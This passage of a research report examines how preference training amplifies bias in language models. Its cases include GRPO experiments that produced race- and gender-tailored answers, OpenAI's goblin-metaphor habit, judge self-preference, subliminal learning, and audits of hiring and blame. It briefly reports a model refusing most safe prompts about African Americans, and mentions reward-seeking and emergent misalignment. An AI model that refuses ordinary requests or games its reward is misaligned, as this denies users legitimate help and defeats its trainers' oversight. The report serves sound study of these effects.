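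The researchers also compared the answers without relying on the judges. They took the answers written for each of two groups, swapped the demographic words where necessary, and scored both sets under the same prompt. Before GRPO, the two sets had nearly the same distribution of rewards. Afterwards, the answers written for a group scored higher under that group's prompt than the answers written for the other group. The policy had learned to write different answers for different groups, and doing so raised its reward.

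### Why comparing answers within a prompt does not cancel the bias

The researchers also scored the same answers under both versions of each prompt. They used answers from the starting model that contained no words that needed swapping, so only the prompt changed.

| Comparison | Average gain under the white or male prompt | Share of answers that scored higher there | Gain for answers written for the white or male prompt | Gain for answers written for the black or female prompt |
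|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and black | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male and female | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

GRPO cancels the average gains, so training with it would not enlarge them. If every answer under the white prompt gains 0.24 points, the gain disappears when GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers sampled for that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same for the exact solution, where a bonus that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

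The difference between the last two columns does not cancel out. Answers gained more from the white prompt if the model had originally written them for that prompt. Demir and colleagues interpret half the difference, 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, as a bonus for content tailored to the person in the prompt. Because these answers contained no swapped words, the tailoring must have been subtle, perhaps in tone or emphasis.

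Suppose a direct list scores 5.3 and a warm, reassuring answer scores 5.1 under a male prompt. Under the female prompt, the list scores 4.9 and the warm answer 5.1. GRPO subtracts each prompt's average score, which removes the male prompt's overall advantage of 0.2 points. The list is still 0.1 points above average for men and 0.1 below for women, and the reverse is true of the warm answer, so GRPO trains the model to give lists to men and reassurance to women.

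### Four remedies

The researchers tried four ways to connect the two prompts during training. Each keeps GRPO and the Skywork model but adds a comparison between the two versions of a pair.

Response Matching penalises the model when it predicts different next words under the two prompts. This worked fairly well on tests with fixed choices. In longer answers, the model inserted short remarks about race or gender into otherwise similar text, and the two answers grew less alike as they went on. A Black user who asked about long-term savings got advice about Black-led financial institutions and statistics about Black savers that sounded made up, while the white user got a standard list.

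Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts, swapping words such as "he" and "she" where needed, and averages the two scores. This lowers the score of an answer that does well for only one group. But the average does not penalise inequality itself, so an answer that scores 10 and 2 beats one that scores 5 and 5. Models trained this way added whole paragraphs of commentary about gender. One explained mortgages plainly to a man but told a woman that fixed rates were safer for her because women have career interruptions.

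Reward Expectation Matching pushes the average reward under one prompt towards the average under the other, but scores under different prompts have no common scale. If identical answers score 0.24 points higher under the white prompt, the averages can be equal only if the answers differ, so training would push towards worse answers for white users or better ones for black users.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping the demographic words. Any bonus attached to the prompt then affects both sets equally. The judges rated this method highest, and its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary disclaimers. It also kept nearly all of the gain in reward.

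None of the four restored the starting model's tendency to answer both versions of a prompt alike. They slowed the growth of bias but didn't stop it, and a model trained with Reward Expectation Matching ended with a much larger gap in yes-or-no decisions than it started with. Even with the transformed version, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than the other group's answers did. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers with leads of that size would win 60% to 73% of comparisons.

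One reason is that the methods add a correction to a reward that still favours tailored answers. Doubling the correction's weight in the transformed method reduced the gap in decisions but lowered the reward and the judges' marks. The two matching methods equalise only average scores, and different advice can get the same average. The word swaps miss names and indirect clues. When the researchers mixed in prompts where race or gender should matter, the gap in decisions grew as much with the methods as without them, though the judges still preferred the corrected models' answers.

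### Amplified by training or created by it

Although the 10,000 conversations used for fine-tuning had no people in them, Qwen3-4B-Base had already learned from a large body of text about people. It could hardly have associated women students with creativity or black patients with culturally competent care otherwise. After fine-tuning, the model's answers showed little of this bias. GRPO then rewarded these existing associations and made them visible.

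The word "amplified" also fits the mathematics, because the exact solution multiplies the starting probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. In this sense, Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, and they place the source in the reward. But a language model gives almost every answer some probability, and the factor can be enormous. An answer with a chance of one in a million and a lead of 0.3 points over the alternatives would reach about 77% at β = 0.02. GRPO would be unlikely to find such an answer directly, since it learns only from the answers it samples, 16 at a time in this experiment. It would have to get there through more common answers that show the same bias more weakly.

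The starting model may also have been invariant partly because it was weak. Demir and colleagues describe it as invariant but unhelpful, and a model that responds little to the details of a request will treat everyone alike. Training it to be more helpful could make it more sensitive to every detail, including race and gender, even with an unbiased reward. But models trained with the remedies reached a similar reward with less bias on most measures, which is some evidence that greater helpfulness did not require all of the growth in bias.

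By this report's definition, the added bias is imported, because the checkpoint before preference training barely showed it and nobody asked for it. But it did not necessarily come from human raters. The Skywork reward model in the scoring test was built on a Qwen3 model, and Christian and colleagues have shown that reward models can inherit values from pretraining. The preference for tailored answers could therefore have come from the preference pairs, Qwen's pretraining text or both. Repeating the experiment with reward models built on different base models would help separate these sources.

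## How a rewarded habit spreads: the goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI traced its models' unwanted habit of using goblin metaphors to a particular reward and published its findings, which developers of widely used products rarely do. The habit was mostly harmless, but it also appeared in conversations where the reward had never applied, and in a later model that launched without the feature responsible.

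### The investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time, and the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

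The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time the company found that many of the creatures appeared in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as a response without that personality.

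These figures don't establish that training was responsible. The system prompt encouraged whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from its reinforcement learning runs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Differences in what users ask about can't explain this result, since both sets of outputs came from the same tasks.

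OpenAI traces the habit to this reward but does not say whether the reward came from a model fitted to human comparisons, an AI judge or something else. It also does not say that human raters liked goblins. The case is therefore good evidence that a flawed reward can create a habit nobody asked for, but not evidence of how raters' preferences get into a reward.

### Beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but its tracking during training showed that use of the two words rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt. As a hypothetical example, if goblins went from appearing in 2% of Nerdy outputs to 4%, they might have gone from 0.02% of other outputs to 0.04%. The second increase is easy to miss in any one conversation, but it affects far more conversations.

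The same network weights produce the text with and without the Nerdy personality prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in the other. Training would confine the word to Nerdy conversations only if something discouraged it elsewhere or the network learned to use it only with that prompt.

Deliberately trained traits can spread in a similar way. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that improvements in alignment extended beyond the subjects used in training. It also points to research on "emergent misalignment", in which models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also behave badly in unrelated settings.

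OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from training the Nerdy personality. The parallel increases support this, but less conclusively than an experiment would. OpenAI does not describe a direct test, such as training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it, and comparing how often they use creature words in ordinary conversations.

### Reusing the model's own answers

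Developers often train models on text that earlier versions wrote, which gives a habit another way to spread. According to OpenAI, the reward for playful style also favoured some answers that happened to contain a creature word. The model then produced more such answers, and some of them became examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training on these examples made the model even more likely to use the word.

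This kind of reuse is normal because post-training has many rounds, each using new model-written answers, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

Repetition also weakens the KL penalty. Suppose answers with a certain trait score 0.096 points higher than the rest, as in the earlier example, and β is 0.1. Under the exact solution, one round of training raises the trait's share from 1% to 2.6%. If the developer trains a new starting model to reproduce those outputs and repeats the process, the share rises to 6.5% after the second round and 15% after the third. After the first round, the penalty keeps the policy close to a starting model that already has more of the trait, so three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at about 0.033.

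GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with the two words. OpenAI does not say how much of the habit came from these examples and how much from the reward, which may still have been in use during part of GPT-5.5's training. A comparison that started at GPT-5.5's SFT checkpoint could therefore have missed the reward's contribution.

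### What OpenAI changed

The habit of using creature words was strongest under the prompt for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. To keep the habit out of later models, the company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing the words.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the model's references to goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's built-in prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex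 without the instruction.

The filter had to cover more than two words, because OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics. Most mentions of frogs, however, were legitimate, so someone had to judge which animals belonged in the answers, even though the habit was easy to recognise.

### Rewarded words and words that come along with them

The Nerdy reward may have favoured the word "goblin" itself, or it may have favoured playful answers, which mention goblins more often. OpenAI's audit can't separate these explanations, because an output that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the output again would help separate them.

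A simple model of reinforcement learning makes the difference clearer. Suppose that each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. The share p of answers with a given trait then changes at this rate:

p · (1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait, and r₀ is the average reward of those without it. A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur in answers that score well for another reason.

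Suppose playful answers earn one point and others earn nothing, whether or not they mention goblins. At first, 30% of answers are playful. Goblins appear in 2% of the playful answers and 0.1% of the rest, or 0.67% overall. Answers with goblins score 0.6 points higher on average because most of them are playful. As training makes every answer playful, the share with goblins triples to 2% and then stops growing. If the word itself earned reward, its share would keep rising. To look for such a reward, a developer could check whether a word becomes more common among equally playful answers.

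Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in real training runs. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, and they report testing it on several training pipelines. They focus on misaligned traits, but the same question applies to verbal habits and to biases about people. A developer who knew which pressure spreads a trait would know what to change.

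The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits spread. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare behaviours that happen to earn reward with reasoning that deliberately seeks it. In the model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. A habit such as mentioning goblins might earn reward in only some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards could help in nearly all of them. This is a hypothesis about reward-seeking, and the goblin case doesn't test it.

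### AI judges and their own writing

A habit can also spread through an AI judge that favours text like its own, because a new model trained on the judge's choices learns to write more like the judge.

This preference is hard to measure, because a judge may choose its own answer because it is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to solve this by comparing answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. In a check on 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, this method agreed with human experts on 79.8% of pairs.

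Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

The Chinese model LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

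Seven of the 20 models were poor judges, choosing the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the two differed greatly in quality. Of the other 13, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral, so a developer can't assume that a capable judge is unbiased.

The baseline, which is meant to remove general preferences for style or length, removes them only partly. It uses each of the other models' answers as the designated answer in turn, which cancels out a preference for bullet points, for example. But if the judge itself writes in bullet points, that preference still shows up as a preference for its own answers. Yang and colleagues' results may therefore reflect both self-recognition and a general preference for certain styles. The effect in training is similar either way, because the new model is rewarded for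 writing like the judge.

Other studies found a more uniform bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers favoured its own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because the study compared judges with one another and did not restrict the comparison to answers of equal quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, also found self-preference in every judge. Models built on Qwen also favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings, so using a different judge from the same family may not help much.

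Yang and colleagues reduced the bias in four models by having the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, whereas asking the judge to reason before choosing sometimes increased it. The researchers recommend checking judges for bias before training on their preferences.

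### Traits carried by unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out goblins because the training examples contained the word. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In some cases, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

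Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. They mostly trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. The effect depended heavily on the size of that addition, called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. When the researchers updated all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

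It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training with Qwen's standard system prompt, it named them 50.4% of the time when the test included that prompt, but only 12.9% of the time when it didn't. The goblins depended less on context, since they also spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and harmless preferences about animals, so they don't establish that preference training passes on biases about people in the same way. But they give developers a reason not to rely on word filters alone when they train on another model's text. Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service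 updates a model.

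## Which groups deployed models favour, and how much preference training explains

OpenAI could trace the cause of its models' mentions of goblins because it had the rewards, the training data and the records of its training runs. Researchers who study how released models treat people usually have only the finished model, so they can measure which group it favours but can't tell whether preference training is responsible.

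The measured biases differ in direction. Some models link a Black dialect to low-status jobs, while others prefer Black job applicants to white ones.

### Prejudice against a dialect

In the matched-guise test, which sociolinguists have used since the 1960s, people hear the same message in two accents and then judge the speakers. Because the content is the same, a difference in judgement reflects an attitude towards the speaker's group. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted this test to look for covert prejudice in language models, which appears when a text suggests someone's race without naming it. They found that this prejudice was strongest in released models trained with RLHF.

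Released models also differ in size, pretraining text and much else, so that result doesn't establish that RLHF caused the prejudice. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore trained models themselves and tested them before and after. They put a tweet in African American Language (AAL), which they call African American English, into a prompt such as "He says '…'. He is" and recorded the probability of each personality trait on a list. They did the same with a version of the tweet in mainstream English. The association score for a trait is:

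score = average of log( P(trait | AAL tweet) / P(trait | mainstream version) )

A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly to AAL, and an unbiased model would score zero on every trait. The base model, Llama 3 8B, linked both the most and the least favourable traits to AAL, and neutral traits to mainstream English.

The researchers trained copies of this model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data in three ways. They used DPO, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which also learns from stored pairs, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which scores new answers with a reward model. None of the three changed the overall pattern much. After DPO, the average trait's score moved 0.175 towards AAL, so a typical trait became about 19% more likely after an AAL tweet relative to a mainstream one. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the shift was 0.053, or about 5%.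 Because these averages combine flattering and unflattering traits, they don't measure whether the model became more hostile. Barnhart and colleagues call the changes marginal, but say preference training amplified covert bias in some cases.

The results for jobs were more clearly unfavourable. When the tweets did not match in meaning, nearly every model linked AAL to less prestigious jobs, however it was trained. The two sets of tweets may have covered different subjects, which could explain part of this. When the prompt named a race, the five traits that each model linked most strongly to Black people were unfavourable on average. Preference training changed these overt associations more than those with AAL, but the measurements are noisy because there are few words for racial groups to test.

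The researchers also applied DPO to Mistral 7B, which started with a different pattern of covert associations and largely kept it. The covert patterns also persisted when they used other preference datasets, made three passes through the data, or translated the data into AAL. Most of the bias in these models was therefore present before DPO. This is compatible with Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models prefer mainstream English, because rewarding a model for answering in one dialect need not change what it associates with speakers of another.

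Commercial post-training is much more extensive than the training in these experiments, which used LoRA and public data. Meta's post-trained version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, came closer to treating favourable and neutral traits alike in the matched test. But it linked the vast majority of traits to mainstream English, so post-training seems to have replaced one bias with another. The comparison covers all of Meta's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the stage responsible.

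### Hiring decisions that favour Black and female applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers to suggest a different race or gender, then asked models whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

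With a simple prompt, the models treated Black and white candidates, and women and men, almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This held for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from Google and Mistral.

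Removing names from the résumés did not solve the problem. Some models became biased again when the researchers added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). These colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, so this result alone does not show whether race or prestige caused the bias.

The researchers helped to resolve the ambiguity by changing the models' internal calculations. They found a direction that represents race, much as Fein and colleagues found one for padding in reward models. They set every résumé's position along it to the midpoint between the two racial groups, rather than removing the direction, and did the same for gender. This usually cut the bias to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It also reduced the bias from college names, even though the researchers had found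 the direction using unrelated synthetic examples, so the models were probably responding to the race that the colleges implied.

The models justified their decisions in neutral terms, so their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The preference is therefore "unexplained" in this report's sense, but preference training may not have caused it. Karvonen and Marks tested finished models and did not compare them before and after that training, so the cause is unknown. Their experiment did show that the same model can look fair with one prompt and biased with another.

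### Blame for the same behaviour

Models also favour women when people ask for advice about their own bad behaviour. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested this with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios. Language models wrote each conflict with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the other person. Other models and human experts removed scenarios that hinted at gender, and the researchers then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In one scenario, the narrator runs a beekeeping business with a partner and has spent the bees' winter sugar budget on something else.

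The researchers sent both versions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had Gemini 3 Pro rate the answers. In conflicts between partners, men received full blame 23 percentage points more often than women on average. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Answers to men also contained 3.3 more punitive words, and the share of the answer expressing empathy was 9 points higher for women. The gaps tended to be smaller when the misconduct was more serious.

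These measurements don't depend much on the rater. GPT-5.4, used as a second rater, agreed with Gemini on the direction of 97.5% of the gaps. Three people who did not know the narrator's gender compared 200 pairs of answers, and their majority view matched the automatic rating in 76% to 83% of the pairs, depending on the measure.

A more important limitation is that changing the narrator of a relationship scenario from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a woman to a man. The models could therefore be harsher on men who do wrong, more protective of women who are wronged, or both. The benchmark's other scenarios, about strangers and colleagues, state only the narrator's gender. In those, the gap in full blame was about 6 points and ratings of how serious the situation was hardly differed, so the narrator's gender has an effect by itself, but a smaller one.

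A later study varied each person's gender separately, using 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Popular AI's *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (2026) summarises the results for four models. The odds of blame fell by 9% to 52% when the person being judged was a woman, and rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 when the other person was a woman. Much of the gap between partners may therefore come from protectiveness towards women. The size of the gap also depends on the test, since Popular AI cites another study in which men averaged only 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to 7.

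Si and colleagues also tested a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, alongside three post-trained models of the same size and family. The table gives the percentage of full blame.

| Model | Man, partner conflict | Woman, partner conflict | Gap | Gap in other conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.3 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7 | 17.0 | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 48.9 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 12.9 |
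| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 71.5 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 6.7 |

In partner conflicts, the post-trained models blame everyone more often than the base model does. That alone could widen the gap between men and women, so it is fairer to compare the odds of full blame. A man's odds were 1.8 times a woman's in the base model and about three to five times a woman's in the post-trained models. So the base model already had some of this bias, and post-training seems to have added more. But in the other conflicts, the gap grew in one post-trained model and shrank in two.

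This comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference training, and only one model size. A base model's answers are also a less reliable guide. In partner conflicts, for instance, the base model blamed men more often but used more punitive words for women.

### The value of lives in different countries

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. The researchers calculated these ratios from the model's answers to many questions that described two outcomes and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer only "A" or "B".

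They first gave each outcome a utility, a score that predicts how often the model prefers it to others. This resembles the way a reward model learns scores from preference pairs, except that the calculation uses normal distributions instead of the logistic function. For each country, they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Here a is how quickly utility rises with the number of lives, and b is the utility of saving one life in that country. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of lives at which two countries have equal utility. If both countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by d, the rate is:

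exp(d / a)

The exchange rate has the same form as the factor by which optimisation multiplies the odds of an answer, so it can also become very large. If d is 0.5, the rate is 1.6 when a is 1 but 12 when a is 0.2. An extreme rate can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers one country, or that the number of survivors has little effect on its choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated such utilities again for countries, religions and animal species. It checks for the second possibility by testing whether saving more members of the same group receives a higher utility.

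The main dispute is over forced choices. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the test with a neutral option, and GPT-4o then treated lives in different countries as equal. They argue that the ranking comes from the method, which makes the model choose even when it has no preference.

Mazeika and colleagues found that an indifferent model tends to pick the same letter every time, whichever outcome it stands for. They asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, which turns this habit into a 50–50 split. If that works, indifference alone would not produce a consistent ranking of countries, but the ranking could still reflect a slight tendency that disappears when the model can decline to choose. Offering a neutral option has its own weakness, because a model may have learned to say that all lives are equal and still treat people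 unequally in practice. Neither format establishes what the model would do in a real decision.

The size of the exchange rates also depends on the task. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them or placed them among software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models to make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such context. The broad ordering of outcomes across categories held, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could reverse a twofold preference but not a tenfold one.

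Which countries a model favours also depends on the question, so it would be misleading to describe a model as simply for or against a country. In Mazeika and colleagues' results, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. An audit of the smaller GPT-4o-mini found that it favoured richer Western places when it compared them on various qualities. Trhlik and colleagues set out to re-examine that audit, and asked their five models similar questions, such as which country has cooler people. Models from Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic leaned towards the Global South, and all five models moved further in that direction when writing a video script.

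Mazeika and colleagues used chat models for most of their experiments and did not compare them with earlier checkpoints. Trhlik and colleagues varied the context but not the stage of training, so neither study shows whether preference training produced the rankings.

### Overcorrection and rival explanations

One hypothesis is that the biases in favour of women and Black people come from overcorrection, where developers train a model not to disparage certain groups and it ends up favouring them. The bias would then be an unintended effect of an intended change, like the low scores that some reward models give to ordinary names for groups.

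Raluca Alexandra Fulgu and Valerio Capraro (2024) tested GPT models for gender bias, as Maier (2026) describes in *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down*. They asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It gave the lowest rating every time when the victim was a woman, but an average of 3.3 when the victim was a man. For abuse, the averages were 1.0 for women and 4.2 for men. For torture they were 4.3 and 4.7, with no clear gap, so GPT-4 rejected harassing a woman more firmly than torturing her. Yet when it ranked the severity of the same acts without any mention of gender, it placed torture above harassment. One possible explanation is that safety training taught the model to react strongly to harassment and abuse of women, which are common subjects of complaint, without changing its general judgement of harm.

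In another test, Fulgu and Capraro asked the models to imagine who had written a childlike sentence. The models almost always chose a girl for stereotypically feminine sentences, such as those about dolls, but they also often chose a girl for stereotypically masculine ones. On a scale from 0 (always following the stereotype) to 1 (always reversing it), GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 on the masculine sentences, GPT-4 scored 0.31 and GPT-4o scored 0.25. None scored above 0.05 on the feminine sentences. Maier attributes the difference to fine-tuning for inclusivity, but Fulgu and Capraro tested only released models, not versions from before that tuning, so the cause remains uncertain here too.

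Overcorrection as the whole explanation doesn't fit Si and colleagues' results, because Qwen3-4B-Base already blamed men more often. If overcorrection alone caused the bias, the base model should show no bias or the opposite one. Overcorrection could still account for some of the later increase in bias in partner conflicts, but other mechanisms could also produce an increase. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, for example, optimising for a general reward made answers depend more on race and gender.

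Pretraining is the main alternative explanation, and Barnhart and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence for it, at least for prejudice against African American Language (AAL). Mazeika and colleagues also favour it. They found that larger models from different companies had more similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. But chat models from different companies can also share example answers, preference datasets and AI judges. To separate these influences, a researcher would have to check whether the base models' preferences were already equally similar.

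Instructions in the prompt could also produce a bias, or bring out one that training had left hidden. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, which might lead a model to favour groups that have faced discrimination. The instructions can't produce the bias alone, because the simple prompts also included them and produced little bias, but they might do so in combination with the company details. Testing the realistic prompts with and without the instructions would separate their effect from that of the company details.

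A preference may also form during the task itself. Trhlik and colleagues let their models write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice, so an early sentence could influence the decision. The effect could build up over longer tasks. Suppose an agent screens job applicants one at a time, happens to accept several from one college, and learns that they did well. It might then favour that college, even though neither the base model nor the preference data contained that preference. Training could still affect how readily the agent generalises from a few cases. To test this, a researcher would need to run the whole task with checkpoints from before and after preference training, because a single question would miss a preference that takes time to form.

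## Why a bias about people matters more than a bias about words

A bias about people often affects someone who never sees the model's output, whereas a reader who dislikes goblin metaphors can see them and delete them. If a recruiter asks a model for a shortlist and the model ranks an applicant lower because of her name, the recruiter sees a list of plausible candidates and the applicant gets a rejection or no reply. Neither can tell that another name would have changed the result, because this kind of bias shows up only across many decisions.

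Word habits are still useful early signs. The same kind of fault in a reward can favour "goblin" or penalise a group's name, and developers can count words far more easily than they can compare decisions. A word habit that nobody requested is therefore a good reason to check the same reward for biases about people. The absence of such habits is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because a biased shortlist may contain no unusual words.

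A preference for certain words can become a bias about people when a model judges their writing. If a screening model gives cover letters extra points for words such as "intricate", applicants who write in another style or dialect are at a disadvantage.

### Decisions, advice and descriptions

A bias can affect a decision about a person, an answer addressed to a person, or a description of a group. Decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant or approve a loan, usually carry the highest stakes. A score lowered by bias can keep an applicant near the cut-off from getting a job, though it does no harm to one who clears the cut-off anyway. Applicants normally don't see the score or the cut-off.

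People who ask a model for advice see only the answer written for them. A woman who asks about mortgages could dispute a remark about women's careers, like the one in Demir and colleagues' experiment. But if she got a less thorough explanation than a man did, she wouldn't know to dispute it, because she would never see his.

A model's bias about a group may not show in any single answer. One story about a male surgeon is harmless, but it is a problem if nearly every surgeon in thousands of stories is a man. Refusals can also do harm. In Chehbouni and colleagues' audit, one model refused most safe prompts about African Americans, which keeps ordinary information from anyone who asks. Members of the group take no part in most of these conversations, so they have little chance to object.

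### How selection magnifies a small tilt

Suppose that a model scores job applicants and the employer interviews everyone above a cut-off. The scores of two groups follow the same bell curve, except that the model takes 0.2 standard deviations off every score in one group. If the cut-off is t standard deviations above the other group's average, the selection rates are:

unaffected group: 1 − Φ(t)
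penalised group: 1 − Φ(t + 0.2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table shows how the gap changes as the employer becomes more selective.

| Unaffected group selected | Penalised group selected | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 84% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 74% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.58% | 58% |

The penalty is hard to see in individual scores, because a randomly chosen member of the penalised group still outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group 44% of the time. But a bell curve thins out increasingly fast towards the top, so when the cut-off is high, the same penalty excludes a larger fraction of the group's members who would otherwise have passed. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and if they thinned out more slowly, the penalty would exclude a smaller fraction at a high cut-off.

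Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that under the four-fifths guideline, US regulators have treated a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. In the example, the model meets the guideline when the employer selects half of the unaffected group, but fails it when the employer selects fewer than about 36% of that group. At a selection rate of 1%, a penalty of 0.09 standard deviations is enough to fail the guideline.

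Strict selection also makes the gap harder to establish. With a penalty of 0.2, the expected gap is statistically significant with about 300 applicants from each group if half of all applicants are selected, but only with about 3,400 from each if 1% are selected. An employer with a few hundred applicants for one post could therefore have a badly skewed shortlist without any statistical evidence of it.

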